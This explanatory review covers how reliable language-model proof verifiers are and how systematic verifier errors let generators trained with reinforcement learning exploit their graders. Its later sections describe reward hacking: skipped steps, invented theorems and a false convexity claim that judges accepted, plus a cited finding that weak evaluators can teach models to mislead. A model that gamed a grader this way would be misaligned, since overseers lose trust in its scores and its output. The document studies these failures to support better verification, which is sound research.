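The study, published in October 2026, tested 20 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning as separate models. None scored as high as 0.70, even with the reference solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the best score was 0.53.

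When given the reference solution and marking scheme, 18 of the 20 models gave higher marks than the experts on average. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, marked too high by 3.1 points, Gemini 3 Pro Preview by 1.4 and GPT-5 by 1.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average was almost exactly right, again because errors in both directions cancelled out. Its individual marks were off by about 1.5 points.

Some models became too harsh when they had only the problem and the solution. Both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from more than a point too generous to about half a point too strict. One possible reason is that the flawed solutions were altered copies of the reference, so a model that compares the two may give credit for the resemblance. Ospanov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

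Taking the most common mark from 16 attempts improved agreement by only about 5% over a single attempt. The errors may have been systematic, but the researchers had also set the models to vary their answers very little, so the 16 attempts were unlikely to differ much.

A more elaborate method worked better for some models. The model first writes a justification for each possible mark from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly picks a mark and rates how fair its justification is, returning most often to marks that look promising or that it has rarely checked. With this method, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's marks went from about 1.4 points too high on average to 0.3, but Qwen3.5-27B's went from 1.8 points too high to 1.0 too low. The method also needs a reference solution, which usually does not exist for a new theorem.

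None of these results is a false positive rate (FPR), because a model that gives a proof 3 points instead of 1 has scored it too high but has not accepted it. The planted errors are also in otherwise competent human solutions, so they may be easier or harder to notice than the errors a generator makes.

The three studies tested no model released after July 2026, so their figures may not describe the newest verifiers.

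### One model, several error rates

A verifier's false positive rate (FPR) depends on both the model and its prompt. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this in November 2025 by giving Qwen3-30B, an open model, three prompts for judging 204 proofs from recent competitions. Under the general prompt, the model had to review each step and report any error. Under another, written for the Open Proof Corpus (a large collection of model-written proofs with human labels), it had to accept proofs that would earn at least five points out of seven. Under the strict prompt, it could accept a proof only if every step was rigorously justified, and it could not repair any gaps itself.

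Each verdict was the majority of five attempts. Precision was 18% with the general prompt, 23% with the corpus prompt and 58% with the strict prompt. The true positive rate was almost 100% with the first two prompts and 87% with the strict one.

Calculating an FPR from these figures would require the base rate, but comparing two prompts on the same proofs does not. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

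FPR = TPR × (1/precision − 1) × base rate / (1 − base rate)

The last factor is the same for every prompt, so it cancels when one FPR is divided by another. The product of the remaining factors is 0.999 × (1/0.183 − 1), or about 4.5, for the general prompt and 0.871 × (1/0.576 − 1), or about 0.64, for the strict prompt. The general prompt's FPR was about seven times as high. It cannot exceed 100%, so the strict prompt's FPR was at most about 14%.

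Differences between models in a benchmark may partly reflect how each one interprets the prompt. A model that accepts 60% of wrong proofs with one prompt might accept far fewer with another, though it would usually also reject more correct ones. With gpt-oss-120b, switching from the general to the strict prompt raised precision from 42% to 94% but lowered the true positive rate from 95% to 45%.

Gonzalez and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme that penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its scores and the experts' scores hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, and they concluded that the model's own standards outweighed the instructions. But the experts had graded only by the more general scheme, so following the stricter one perfectly could also have lowered the agreement. The two studies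 also tested different kinds of instructions, since Gonzalez and colleagues restricted which theorems a proof could use, while Mahdavi and colleagues changed how much justification any step needed.

### Wrong labels and easy shortcuts

Measured error rates also depend on the accuracy of the human labels. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the labels in the Open Proof Corpus are correct. Majority-vote grades from gpt-oss-120b matched the labels on 87.7% of the corpus's test proofs. These figures are so close that the test cannot reliably rank strong verifiers, because a disagreement may be the annotator's mistake. For the same reason, the researchers trained only weaker models on the labels.

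Suppose a set contains 500 correct and 500 wrong proofs, and annotators mislabel 10% of each. The 500 proofs labelled wrong then include 50 correct ones. A perfect verifier accepts those 50 and appears to have an FPR of 10%. A verifier with a true FPR of 30% and a TPR of 90% appears to have an FPR of 36%.

Labelling errors can also make a verifier look better than it is. If the annotators and the verifier miss the same subtle gap, the proof is labelled correct and the false positive counts as a true positive. Label noise of about 10% could not by itself produce false positive rates of 50% or 60%, but it could easily explain a difference of a few points between two models.

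Some test sets also let a verifier score well without following the argument. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule for the Open Proof Corpus that marks a proof correct if the text contains three hyphens in a row and the problem does not contain the word "triangle", and wrong otherwise. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 64% for Qwen3-8B and 61% for GPT-4.1, both of which read the proofs.

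The rule works because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, separate sections with three hyphens. Neither feature affects whether a particular argument is valid.

A small classifier did even better, although it received only a numerical summary of each problem and proof from a small language model. It was right 75% of the time, more often than Claude Sonnet 4. The smallest verifier trained in the Proof-RM work reached almost the same accuracy, 75.7%, on proofs from this corpus. Accuracy at this level is not evidence that the verifier followed the mathematics, though it does not show that the verifier relied on shortcuts either.

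In training, shortcuts like these would be worse than random errors because a generator can easily add three hyphens to every proof, though it usually cannot change a problem's subject.

### A stricter verifier or a better one

To keep such shortcuts from working, Mahdavi and colleagues chose 19 hard competition problems with whole-number answers and collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers for each problem. Knowing a problem's subject then gives no advantage, and a verifier that guesses has a precision of 50%. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) also uses final-answer problems in its benchmark of proof quality, partly to avoid known biases in judging whole proofs.

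Mahdavi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B on the Open Proof Corpus, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human label. On the 204 competition proofs, precision with the corpus prompt rose from 23% to 54%, while the TPR fell only from almost 100% to 95%. By the same calculation as before, the FPR fell to about a quarter of its earlier value.

The results were different on the final-answer problems. Half of the solutions have the right answer, so here the FPR follows directly from the published precision and TPR.

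| Prompt and training | Precision | TPR | FPR (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 58% | 75% | 54% |
| Corpus prompt | 60% | 67% | 44% |
| Strict prompt | 65% | 16% | 8% |
| Corpus prompt, after training | 63% | 17% | 10% |

Training cut the false positive rate from 44% to 10%, but the true positive rate fell almost as sharply. The trained model accepted far fewer solutions, and its precision, the share of accepted solutions that were correct, rose by only two points, which is within the normal variation between runs.

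Some of these rejections may have been justified, because a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. That would explain part of the low TPR, but not the low precision. More than a third of the solutions that the trained model accepted had a wrong final answer, so they must have contained an error.

Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that training mainly taught the model to recognise the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, and to set a better threshold for acceptance. Training with the strict prompt supports this. It made the model more lenient, and on the competition proofs precision fell from 58% to 50% while the TPR rose from 87% to 96%. When the model started out lenient, training made it stricter, and it ended up with a similar balance between precision and TPR.

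The evidence covers only 19 problems and one model. The researchers think that more training on harder proofs might improve the model's grasp of the mathematics. Style may also have helped with the competition proofs, since Gemini had written most of the correct ones. Still, the result shows why an FPR should be reported with a TPR, since a verifier can lower its FPR by rejecting more proofs, including correct ones.

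Even GPT-5, a much stronger verifier, accepted some wrong proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had it judge 48 proofs of the two hardest problems from the 2025 USAMO, all written by the weaker gpt-oss-120b and all wrong. GPT-5 accepted 7 of them, an FPR of about 15%, though with so few proofs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%. Its accuracy was therefore about 85%, even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five attempts eliminated the false positives.

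## Why do false positives matter so much in reinforcement learning?

On hard problems, most of a generator's proofs are wrong, so even a verifier with a low false-positive rate (FPR) accepts many wrong proofs. Training then makes the generator more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones. If the verifier's errors are random, the generator mainly learns more slowly. But if the verifier keeps accepting one kind of wrong proof, the generator can learn to write that kind, and the FPR measured before training then no longer reliably predicts how often the verifier accepts wrong proofs.

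### When few proofs are correct

Suppose 5% of a generator's proofs on a set of hard problems are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 proofs, 500 are correct and 9,500 are wrong.

| FPR | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 475 | 2,850 | 14% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 475 | 95 | 83% |

Even with an FPR of 5%, far lower than any general-purpose model achieved on AdvancedMathBench, half of the rewarded proofs are wrong. The rates GPT-5.5 achieved on that benchmark at its highest setting would give a precision of about 13% here, or perhaps somewhat more on proofs that are easier to judge. Accepting more of the correct proofs hardly helps. At an FPR of 30%, raising the TPR from 95% to 100% increases precision only from 14% to 15%.

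A generator can still learn from a grader with low precision. In the first row of the table, a correct proof has a 95% chance of a reward and a wrong one has a 30% chance, so correct proofs receive more reward on average. But the generator can learn from this difference only if it writes some correct proofs.

### Problems the generator cannot solve

If every attempt at a problem is wrong, every accepted attempt is a false positive. With a false positive rate of 5% and independent errors, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of 64 wrong attempts is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. Even with a rate of 1%, the chance is about 47%.

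GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group, so a rare acceptance has a large effect. If the verifier accepts one attempt out of 64, the group's standard deviation is only about 0.12, and the accepted attempt gets an advantage of +7.9. If it accepts half of them, each accepted attempt gets +1. The larger advantage helps the generator learn from a rare correct proof of a hard problem, but it reinforces a rare false positive just as strongly.

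The 96% figure assumes that the verifier's errors on the 64 attempts are independent, but one generator's attempts at a problem tend to resemble each other. At the opposite extreme, a verifier might accept every attempt on 5% of the problems and none on the rest. Its FPR would also be 5%, but only 5% of the problems would produce a false positive. GRPO would learn nothing even from these, because all the attempts in a group would get the same score. The dangerous cases lie between these extremes, where the verifier accepts one style of wrong proof and the generator uses that style in some of its attempts, so GRPO reinforces it.

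### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose first that the errors are purely random, so that the chance of acceptance depends only on whether a proof is correct. If a share p of the generator's proofs is correct, the expected reward is

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 30%, a generator that is right 5% of the time has an expected reward of about 0.33, which greatly overstates its ability. But the generator can increase its expected reward only by increasing p, the probability that it is right. The gradient therefore points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier, but is only TPR − FPR, or 0.65, times as large.

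In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove the same result in terms of the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of correct answers that a verifier rejects. Their factor, 1 − FPR − FNR, is the same quantity. More samples or larger steps can partly make up for the smaller gradient. A one-point increase in either FPR or FNR reduces the factor by the same amount.

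GRPO breaks this symmetry because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Let a be the expected reward from the formula above. In a large group, the expected update is then the following fraction of what a perfect verifier would give:

(TPR − FPR) × √(p(1 − p)) / √(a(1 − a))

The table compares a verifier whose only error is accepting 30% of wrong proofs with one whose only error is rejecting 30% of correct proofs.

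| Share of proofs that are correct | Update left with 30% false positives | Update left with 30% false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 80% | 81% | 56% |

When correct proofs are rare, false positives do much more damage than false negatives. They make up most of the accepted proofs, so a reward is no longer unusual and brings only a small advantage. When most proofs are correct, false negatives do more damage because they make up most of the rejected proofs, so a rejection brings only a small negative advantage. The calculation suggests that experiments on easy and hard problems can rank the two errors in opposite orders. However, it does not cover small groups, and it ignores GRPO's drift penalty and its clipping rule, which limits how far one update can change the generator.

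All of this assumes, as Cai and colleagues state, that the verifier's chance of making an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. If it also depends on other features of the answer, the expected update contains an extra term, the covariance between the errors and the generator's choices. For example, if a verifier tends to overlook gaps that follow the word "clearly", this term pushes the generator towards writing "clearly". The term is a bias, so collecting more samples does not remove it.

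### Systematic errors change what training aims at

The effect of such a bias is easiest to see at the end of training. Reinforcement learning of this kind usually tries to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the trained generator, π₀ is the generator before training, and the KL divergence measures how far the first has drifted from the second. The number β sets the strength of this penalty.

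The best possible generator has a simple form. It takes the starting probability of each answer y, multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the answer's reward, and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

We can check this by solving the equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

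Suppose that 2% of the generator's proofs are correct and the verifier always accepts them. Another 6% contain an error that the verifier always misses, such as citing a plausible lemma that does not exist. The verifier always rejects the remaining 92%. The initial FPR is 6 out of 98, or about 6%, which would be an excellent result on any benchmark in the previous section.

The next table shows the optimal generator as the penalty weakens. The last column gives the result for a verifier with the same initial false positive rate but random errors.

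| β | Expected reward | Correct proofs | FPR | Correct proofs with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| 1 | 19% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 10% | 33% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 93% | 23% | 91% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 25% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

As β goes to zero, the expected reward approaches 1, but only 25% of the proofs are correct. Correct proofs and the flawed proofs that the grader accepts both earn a reward of 1, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and there are three flawed proofs for every correct one throughout training. With random errors, a wrong proof earns only 0.06 on average, so training favors correct proofs over wrong ones.

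In this example, the verifier's FPR rises from 6% to almost 100% even though the verifier does not change, because the generator stops writing the wrong proofs that the verifier catches. Training raises the share of correct proofs from 2% to 25%, but someone who watched only the reward would conclude that the generator had become nearly perfect.

In practice the penalty does little to prevent this. Cai and colleagues set β to 0.001, and at that value the formula multiplies the probability of a rewarded answer by e^1000 relative to an unrewarded one. Limited training and sampling hold a real generator back instead, because a short run can end well before the optimum and a flaw that never appears in a sampled proof never earns a reward.

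### When correct proofs sometimes fail

The outcome gets worse if the verifier also makes mistakes on correct proofs. Keep the same example, but let the verifier reject each correct proof with a probability of 20%. A correct proof now earns 0.8 on average, while the flawed kind still earns 1. At the optimum, the ratio of correct to flawed proofs is

(2/6) × exp(−0.2/β)

which falls to zero as β does.

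As β falls, the share of correct proofs first rises, to about 10% at β = 0.25, because correct proofs and false positives both displace the 92% that the verifier always rejects. It then drops to 4% at β = 0.1 and 0.6% at β = 0.05. Over the same range, the expected reward climbs from 78% to 99.9%. A run that followed this path would appear to be working at first, and the reward would not show when the proofs began to get worse.

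The verifier can also reject correct proofs systematically. Suppose it always rejects half of them, for example those that use an unfamiliar method. Correct proofs that it accepts then make up 1% of the initial proofs, and flawed proofs that it accepts make up 6%. The share of correct proofs therefore levels off at 1 in 7, or about 14%.

As the penalty weakens, the generator concentrates on whichever kind of proof has the highest average reward, and the overall false positive rate (FPR) is not enough to identify that kind. If a verifier accepts every kind of wrong proof 30% of the time and correct proofs 95% of the time, training still favors correct proofs. It may not favor them when the verifier's FPR is only 6%, if all the false positives share one kind of flaw that the verifier always accepts.

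### The cost of false negatives

A verifier that rejects anything doubtful can also hinder training. It may reject correct proofs, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every proof scores zero.

Suppose a verifier with an FPR of zero grades groups of 16 proofs, of which 5% are correct on average. About 46% of the groups contain no rewarded proof if the TPR is 95%, and about 67% if it is 50%. The share of useful groups, those with at least one rewarded proof, therefore falls from 54% to 33%, and the generator has to produce roughly 1.6 times as many groups to get the same number of useful ones.

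A low TPR also makes the remaining false positives more harmful. With an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 95%, the verifier accepts only wrong proofs in about 26% of the groups, so GRPO reinforces only wrong proofs there. Lowering the TPR to 50% raises this share to about 37%.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that false negatives matter in practice. A rule-based program checked a model's answers to mathematics problems against the known final answers. Two language models then re-examined about 226,000 answers that the program had rejected, and both judged 38.5% of them correct. A manual review of 200 of the answers both accepted found that 199 were correct. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was words in the answer, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

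The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of the correct ones, so it is not an FNR. If the program had accepted 800 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, then 77 of the 200 rejected answers would be correct and the FNR would be about 9%. If it had accepted only 200, again all correct, the FNR would be about 61%.

Xu and colleagues also measured the effect on training with groups of eight answers per problem. The program found no correct answer in the group for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% when language models did the checking. The gap was largest early in training. The researchers then trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck the answers that the program rejected. This made training faster and raised the share of problems solved by up to 10% on their tests.

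This is a good argument for fixing false negatives when false positives are already rare, as they are with a program that compares final answers. But a proof verifier often has a high false positive rate, and a second model that rechecks rejected proofs would probably also accept some wrong ones.

### Experiments with injected errors

The cleanest way to test the theory is to add errors to an accurate verifier. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) did this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, on 374 short Python tasks, each with three automated tests. For each group of 16 programs the model wrote, they reversed all the group's test results with a fixed probability. They then evaluated the trained model on 90 other tasks, using the true test results.

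| Probability of reversal | Average score late in training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

At error rates up to 20%, the average loss was under one point on a 100-point scale. That is smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Even so, the generator, which had scored 0.487 before training, clearly learned a great deal from rewards that were often wrong.

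The random-error theory explains this well. Reversing every result in a group reverses every advantage, and if that happens with probability q, the average advantage is 1 − 2q times the true one. When q is 20%, the average advantage has the same sign as the true one and 60% of its size. When q is 50%, the average is zero, and the only remaining signal is a penalty for failing to produce a code block, which the researchers never reversed. That penalty may also explain part of the improvement at lower error rates, because the untrained model often ran out of space before it finished an answer.

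A proof verifier that accepts one wrong proof does not usually reverse its verdicts on the other 15 in the group. Plesner and colleagues also tested errors on single programs, reversing each result with a probability of 10%. The best score was then 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups at the same rate and 0.900 with no errors. Only two runs support the figure for single programs, but a lower score makes sense because single errors make the ranking within a group less reliable, while reversing the whole group leaves its standard deviation unchanged.

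The researchers also varied the FPR and the FNR separately, in 25 combinations. Each error again affected a whole group, so a false positive made every program in it pass and a false negative made every program fail. Either way, all the scores became equal and gave no information about correctness. Plesner and colleagues point out that swapping the two rates therefore makes almost no difference to the signal, so these runs cannot show which error is worse.

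In all the experiments with injected errors, the researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up again. A flawed program that passed once would probably fail the next time, so the generator had no consistent grading error to exploit. The finding that 20% noise is nearly harmless therefore applies to errors that do not repeat.

Cai and colleagues injected errors into a checker of final answers and found more damage. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, using a checker with a false positive rate of 20%. Its false negative rate was 5% for answers in a standard format and 45% for answers in formats that often confuse checkers, such as decimals. Each error was determined by the problem and the answer's text, so the same answer to the same problem always got the same verdict.

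The model's average first-attempt score on six mathematics tests fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after. The random-error formula predicts a slow improvement instead, because the true positive rate exceeded the false positive rate by 35 points even for the difficult formats. When the researchers corrected the rewards for the error rates, the score rose to about 31%, which suggests that the verdicts still contained useful information.

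Noisy rewards also hurt skills that the training did not target. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, fell from 60.7% to 50.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when trained with noisy rewards. With error-free rewards, it scored 61.1%. The formula does not predict such side effects because it describes only the average direction of an update, not the disturbance each wrong reward causes.

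*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) summarises two further studies that injected grading errors. Mitsuhashi and colleagues added random errors on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found false negatives more damaging than false positives. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira and colleagues) added systematic errors on arithmetic. Its results ranged from slower learning to complete collapse, and the overall error rate did not predict the outcome.

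### Language models as the source of reward

Injected errors are easy to control, but they may not resemble the errors of a real verifier. Cai and colleagues also compared two real sources of reward, a rule-based checker and a language model judge, on mathematics problems with final answers. The table shows the average share of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Generator | Before training | Trained with rule-based checker | Trained with language-model judge |
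|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% |

The judge gave worse results for all four generators, and Llama ended below its starting point.

Cai and colleagues had a rule-based checker and a language model each grade 500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to show how the two kinds of verifier fail. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language model rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. The researchers report the 168 as a rate of 33.6%, but this is a share of all 500 answers, so the false positive rate must be higher.

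The same generator solved 52.0% of these problems before training, which suggests that about 240 of the 500 answers were wrong. On that rough estimate, the judge's FPR would be around 70% and its TPR about 69%, so it would be no more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one.

Any improvement in the Qwen models is surprising if a similar judge supplied the training rewards. Plesner and colleagues cite research in which Qwen models got better at mathematics even with incorrect rewards, and a later paper that disputes this. Gains by Qwen models are therefore weak evidence that a verifier works. The comparison does not isolate the effect of false positives, because the judge also made more false negatives than the rule-based checker.

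Plesner and colleagues also replaced their tests with language model judges, which read each program without running it and predicted whether it would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the generator's true score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the true score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising.

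Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, so a low TPR does not explain the smaller judge's failure. Its precision was lower, which suggests that false positives were the cause. But each judge graded programs from its own generator, and precision also falls when a generator writes fewer correct programs. The experiment also had only one run per judge, so it is consistent with the theory of systematic errors but does not confirm it.

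### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the kind of error studied. Plesner and colleagues found a high tolerance for errors that changed at random from one reading to the next. Their language-model judges, however, used settings meant to give the same verdict on the same program every time, so a flaw that passed once would pass again, and the generator trained with the smaller judge got worse. This matches the example above, in which random errors led to 99.6% correct proofs and systematic errors with the same initial FPR led to 25%.

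Egashira and colleagues' result is also consistent with this explanation. In the example, the share of correct proofs levels off when the verifier always accepts both correct proofs and one kind of flawed proof, and it collapses when the verifier sometimes rejects the correct ones. Neither outcome depends much on the overall error rate. Arunkumar and colleagues' short summary does not establish whether the same mechanism caused the collapses in arithmetic. In their own experiments on explaining access-control decisions, random noise weakened learning, while generators exploited some overly lenient verifiers.

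The difficulty of the problems probably explains another part. GSM8K is easy for most current models. If Mitsuhashi and colleagues' generator already solved most of the problems, their finding is consistent with the earlier table: when 80% of attempts are correct, a given rate of false negatives weakens GRPO's update more than the same rate of false positives. When only 5% are correct, false positives weaken it more. Hard proof problems are closer to the 5% case, at least early in training, so the ranking of the two errors on GSM8K should not guide the design of proof verifiers.

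Xu and colleagues started from a checker with very few false positives, so almost all the errors left to fix were false negatives. Cai and colleagues used smaller generators, a different task and groups of eight instead of 16. Any of these differences could have made training more fragile than in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. No study varied these factors one at a time, so the poor result with format-dependent errors remains partly unexplained.

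None of these experiments used proofs, and proof verifiers make at least some systematic errors. For example, some models are lenient towards proofs in combinatorics. Plesner and colleagues found that training tolerated 20% random noise, but this does not show that it would tolerate a proof verifier with an FPR of 20% unless someone has checked that the verifier does not accept particular kinds of wrong proof more often than others.

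## How does a generator come to exploit its verifier?

A few of the proofs a generator writes in training happen to contain errors that the verifier misses. These proofs earn a reward, so the generator writes similar ones more often, and the verifier accepts a growing share of its wrong proofs. Researchers have measured this process on short mathematical answers and several other tasks, but there is much less evidence from proofs in ordinary prose.

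### From a chance error to a habit

Suppose a generator skips the hardest step in one of every 10,000 proofs by claiming that the remaining algebra is routine, and the verifier usually accepts these proofs. If each training step uses about 1,000 proofs, such a proof appears about once every ten training steps.

Suppose the generator writes a flawed proof that skips steps, and the verifier accepts it but rejects the other 15 attempts in its group. GRPO then gives the flawed proof an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. This makes the generator slightly more likely to skip steps in the same way, even on other problems, because the same parameters produce all its proofs. An error that depends on the details of one problem can hardly spread like this, but a turn of phrase or a way of skipping steps can, because it can work on thousands of problems.

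The advantage shrinks as the habit spreads, and it reaches zero once every proof in a group receives a reward. The habit can then persist even if the generator could have learned to write correct proofs instead.

A generator can come to exploit its verifier without having a plan at any step. *ProofVerifier* (2026), a paper on training verifiers, similarly argues that some garbled analyses arise by chance and would matter little if training never rewarded them.

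*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, separates errors that the generator can learn to trigger from errors tied to particular inputs. A grader's leniency towards combinatorics proofs is tied to the input, because the generator does not choose its problems. According to the review, input-tied errors slowly erode accuracy or stay bounded, while errors that the generator can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse.

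Training changes which wrong proofs the generator writes, so the false-positive rate (FPR) measured beforehand no longer applies, as in the earlier example where it rose from 6% to almost 100%. But the FPR can also rise without exploitation. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier whose FPR rose from 32% to 83% (its true-negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17) as the generators it graded got stronger. Stronger generators probably make fewer obvious errors, whether or not they have trained on that verifier's scores. To show exploitation, researchers have to compare the verifier's scores with independent grades of the same outputs throughout training.

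### QED-Nano's training run

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how they trained a generator on a proof verifier's scores. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems from a collection of about 5,000 at olympiad level.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point marking scheme for each problem. GPT-OSS-20B, a small, fast open model, marked every proof against its scheme, and GRPO used these marks as rewards in groups of 16 proofs. In the final version of training, the generator worked on each problem in several rounds, and a second model summarised its progress after each round.

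This set-up left room for exploitation in two ways. The researchers did not penalize the model for drifting from the starting model. They also removed problems on which every attempt failed, but GPT-OSS-20B had graded those attempts too, so a problem the model could not solve would have stayed in the training set if the grader had wrongly accepted an attempt at it.

The table shows the results as percentages. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs for the first two benchmarks, and the third has final answers that can be checked.

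| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With a long search for each problem | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised the ProofBench score, which a stronger judge assigns, by 11.6 points. If the generator had only learned to write proofs that GPT-OSS-20B wrongly accepts, this score should not have risen so much, unless both models overlook the same errors. The ten-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is better evidence of real progress, because persuasive writing cannot make a wrong final answer correct. Some of this gain may have come from shorter responses, since the model often rambled until it ran out of space after the imitation stage, and reinforcement learning reduced the length of its responses.

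The score on IMO-ProofBench barely changed. Qu and colleagues took their grading prompt and method for writing marking schemes from the ProofBench paper, so the generator may have partly learned what that style of marking rewards. They did not run an experiment to distinguish this from other explanations, such as a difference in difficulty.

### The human check

An experienced evaluator from the team also graded proofs of 14 problems by hand, including all six from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each problem had two proofs, one from QED-Nano alone and one from a search in which the model writes many proofs, grades them itself and improves the best ones. The evaluator agreed with Gemini 3 Pro on most problems, and the team found no clear evidence of reward hacking against it.

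Gemini's score and the evaluator's score differed widely only on the search's proof of the second IMO problem, which is about two intersecting circles. Gemini gave the proof 7 points and the evaluator gave it 0. The proof replaces the geometry with a long calculation in coordinates. It uses one letter for two things, contains a wrong formula, and skips a major computation with the remark that the simplification is straightforward.

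The judge was also more generous in every smaller disagreement that the evaluator's notes describe. For example, it gave 6 points to a proof that missed some of the solutions, while the evaluator gave it 4. In a few cases the evaluator blamed the marking scheme rather than the judge. For one problem, the scheme gave a point for merely restating the question.

Another of the search's proofs relied on the false claim that a function is convex, and presented the first derivative as the second. The evaluator gave it 0, called the move "quite sneaky" and said the verifier should have noticed. The evaluator probably meant the search's own checking stage, since the team counted only one large discrepancy with Gemini. The substitution need not have been deliberate, because a search that keeps whatever passes its checks will sometimes keep a chance error.

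On both of these problems, QED-Nano without the search had written a proof worth 6 points. Selecting proofs by a verifier's verdict can favour errors that the verifier misses, even though selection doesn't change the model's parameters. Overall, though, the search raised the evaluator's total from 32 to 55 of 98 points.

A check this small can rule out only widespread exploitation. If a learned flaw affected one problem in ten, a sample of 14 would miss it 23% of the time. The evaluator also did not work through every proof. According to the notes, the evaluator trusted the judge on one long coordinate calculation.

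The main weakness is that the check compared the evaluator with Gemini, while the generator had trained on marks from GPT-OSS-20B. If GPT-OSS-20B wrongly accepts a proof that Gemini and the evaluator both reject, the check records agreement. A larger sample would not fix this. Detecting whether the generator exploited GPT-OSS-20B would require GPT-OSS-20B's marks on these proofs, preferably from before and after training.

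Qu and colleagues do not regard the large discrepancy as deliberate reward hacking, because other models often tried similar approaches to the same problem. Regardless of intent, those attempts suggest that the approach did not originate in this training run.

### Features that could spread

A feature of wrong proofs can become more common during training if the generator sometimes produces it and the verifier tends to accept proofs that have it. Several candidate features appear in the evaluator's notes, and others are only conjectures.

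| Feature | In QED-Nano's proofs | Accepted in a wrong proof | Made more common by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped computation | Yes | Yes, by Gemini in one proof | Not measured |
| Very long calculation | Yes | Yes, in the same proof | Not measured |
| Theorem that may not exist | Yes | No sign of it | Not measured |
| Closing statement that the proof is correct | Yes | No, the proof was correct | No, the search's prompt caused it |
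| Confident tone | Not reported | Not reported | Conjecture |

The evaluator gave 2 points to a proof of the third IMO problem. The proof contained a theorem that the evaluator could not find anywhere and that may have been invented.

Length is harder to classify. Responses grew longer when Qu and colleagues trained the original model directly, but shorter when they started from the imitation-trained model. These lengths include the model's reasoning before the proof, so we can't tell from them whether longer proofs earned higher marks.

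*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites two earlier studies, which found that feedback from an evaluator who cannot fully check a claim can teach a model to mislead. Human graders are in much the same position as language models when a proof of several pages skips a computation, because people also struggle to check long calculations.

### Reports from other training runs

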